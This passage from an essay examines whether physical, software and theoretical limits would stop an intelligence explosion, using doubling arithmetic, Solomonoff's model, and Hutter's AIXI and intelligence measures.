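| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5 × 10³⁵ | 119 | Far less than a second before | Far less than a second |

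The first ten doublings take all but a day and a half of the four years, so whether another 10 or another 109 are possible barely changes the date. A limit after two doublings would matter much more, because research would then stay at four times its original speed, a large improvement but hardly an explosion.

The last two rows are useful only as arithmetic, because the 119th round would be shorter than the time light takes to cross a proton, too short for the researchers to design or build anything. If delays that never got shorter made up a tenth of the first round, reaching Lloyd's ultimate limit would take about 27 years instead of four.

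A real limit would probably also slow progress before the researchers reached it. We can allow for this by multiplying the growth rate in the continuous version of the series by 1 − s/F, which falls to zero as their speed, s, approaches the maximum:

ds/dt = ks²(1 − s/F)

Without a limit, the researchers' speed in this version becomes infinite after 2.9 years. If F is 200, they reach 90 per cent of the maximum speed after 3.0 years, so the gradual slowdown hardly matters. If F is 4, they take 4.5 years to reach 90 per cent of the maximum, which is only 3.6 times their starting speed.

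Solomonoff's model gives a similar result if the price of computing stops falling some time after t = 0 and buyers keep spending ten million dollars a year.

| Total fall in the price of computing after t = 0 | Time until the community is 100 times its original size |
| --- | --- |
| 14-fold | 77 years |
| 87-fold | 20 years |
| 1,000-fold | 11.3 years |
| No limit | 10.9 years |

Software has limits too. Forethought estimates that it could improve by a factor of about 10¹², or 40 doublings, before reaching an effective limit. The estimate compares the computing needed to train a future AI model with the computing a human brain does over a lifetime of learning, then allows for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. This involves a lot of guesswork, and the estimates range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵. But on the earlier assumptions for the software loop, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling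 in six months, ten doublings take 3.1 years and all forty take 4.5. An error of a few orders of magnitude in the limit would therefore have little effect on when software reaches it.

Good's argument doesn't need unlimited growth either. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that Good was concerned mainly with how an explosion would begin. A distant physical limit does not stop a machine slightly better than its designers from producing one that is much better.

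### Whether intelligence has a maximum

Some tasks have a best possible performance that even unlimited computing power cannot exceed. Hutter's simplest example is a world consisting only of noughts and crosses. A perfect player never loses, and no player in that world can be more intelligent, even one that thinks a million times faster.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. This would take far too much computation to be practical, so players can keep approaching perfection without reaching it. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

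These games also show why faster hardware may achieve less than its speed suggests. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists computational complexity among Walsh's objections to the singularity. Suppose a planner must make a series of yes-or-no decisions and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. Each additional decision doubles the work. A machine that can handle 50 decisions today could handle only 169 after the 119 doublings in the table. But people rarely need the best possible plan, and a more intelligent planner might find a method that does not check every combination.

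Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Scores run from 0 to 1, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, scores highest. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it, because it needs infinite computation.

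In an earlier technical report, Hutter explained that AIXI was meant to define the problem of AI as well as solve it. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because it is hard to specify exactly what counts as driving well.

If AIXI has the highest possible score, intelligence cannot grow without limit on this scale. Hutter acknowledged that this seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. But the limit exists partly because the measure averages scores between 0 and 1, and such an average can never exceed 1. We therefore cannot infer from the maximum how much more an agent near the top could do than a human.

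Changing the scale can even make the limit disappear. Hutter imagined a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1 in one unit of time. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − I), the same program becomes infinitely intelligent when it reaches perfection.

Ord's example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes can be measured on these two scales. If I is the share of moves the system makes without a mistake, the second scale is the average number of moves per mistake.

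| Share of moves without a mistake (I) | Average moves per mistake, 1/(1 − I) | Chance of playing 40 moves without a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.6% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% |

Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, because a program that improves by 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent, even if that makes it perfect. The last column mostly supports him, since improving from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the game completely, but improving beyond 0.999 makes little difference. But he conceded that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which agents survived or gained power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

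A maximum would prevent an explosion only if people were already close to it, a possibility Hutter considered. Behaviour that looks irrational can turn out to be sensible once we know what someone was trying to achieve, so people might already be nearly as good as possible at reaching their goals. In that case, more advanced minds would differ from us mainly in speed and information, and we could understand a recording of their society by playing it in slow motion.

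He doubted that people are so close to the limit, although he could not rule it out. He saw no good argument for placing humans near the top of the range that biology allows, let alone the range open to machines. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a review of research on human expertise, similarly concludes that AI could become substantially better than people at imagining what will happen and at recognizing patterns, even though there are real limits on how well anyone can predict events. It adds that AI might master fields that are currently too difficult for us.
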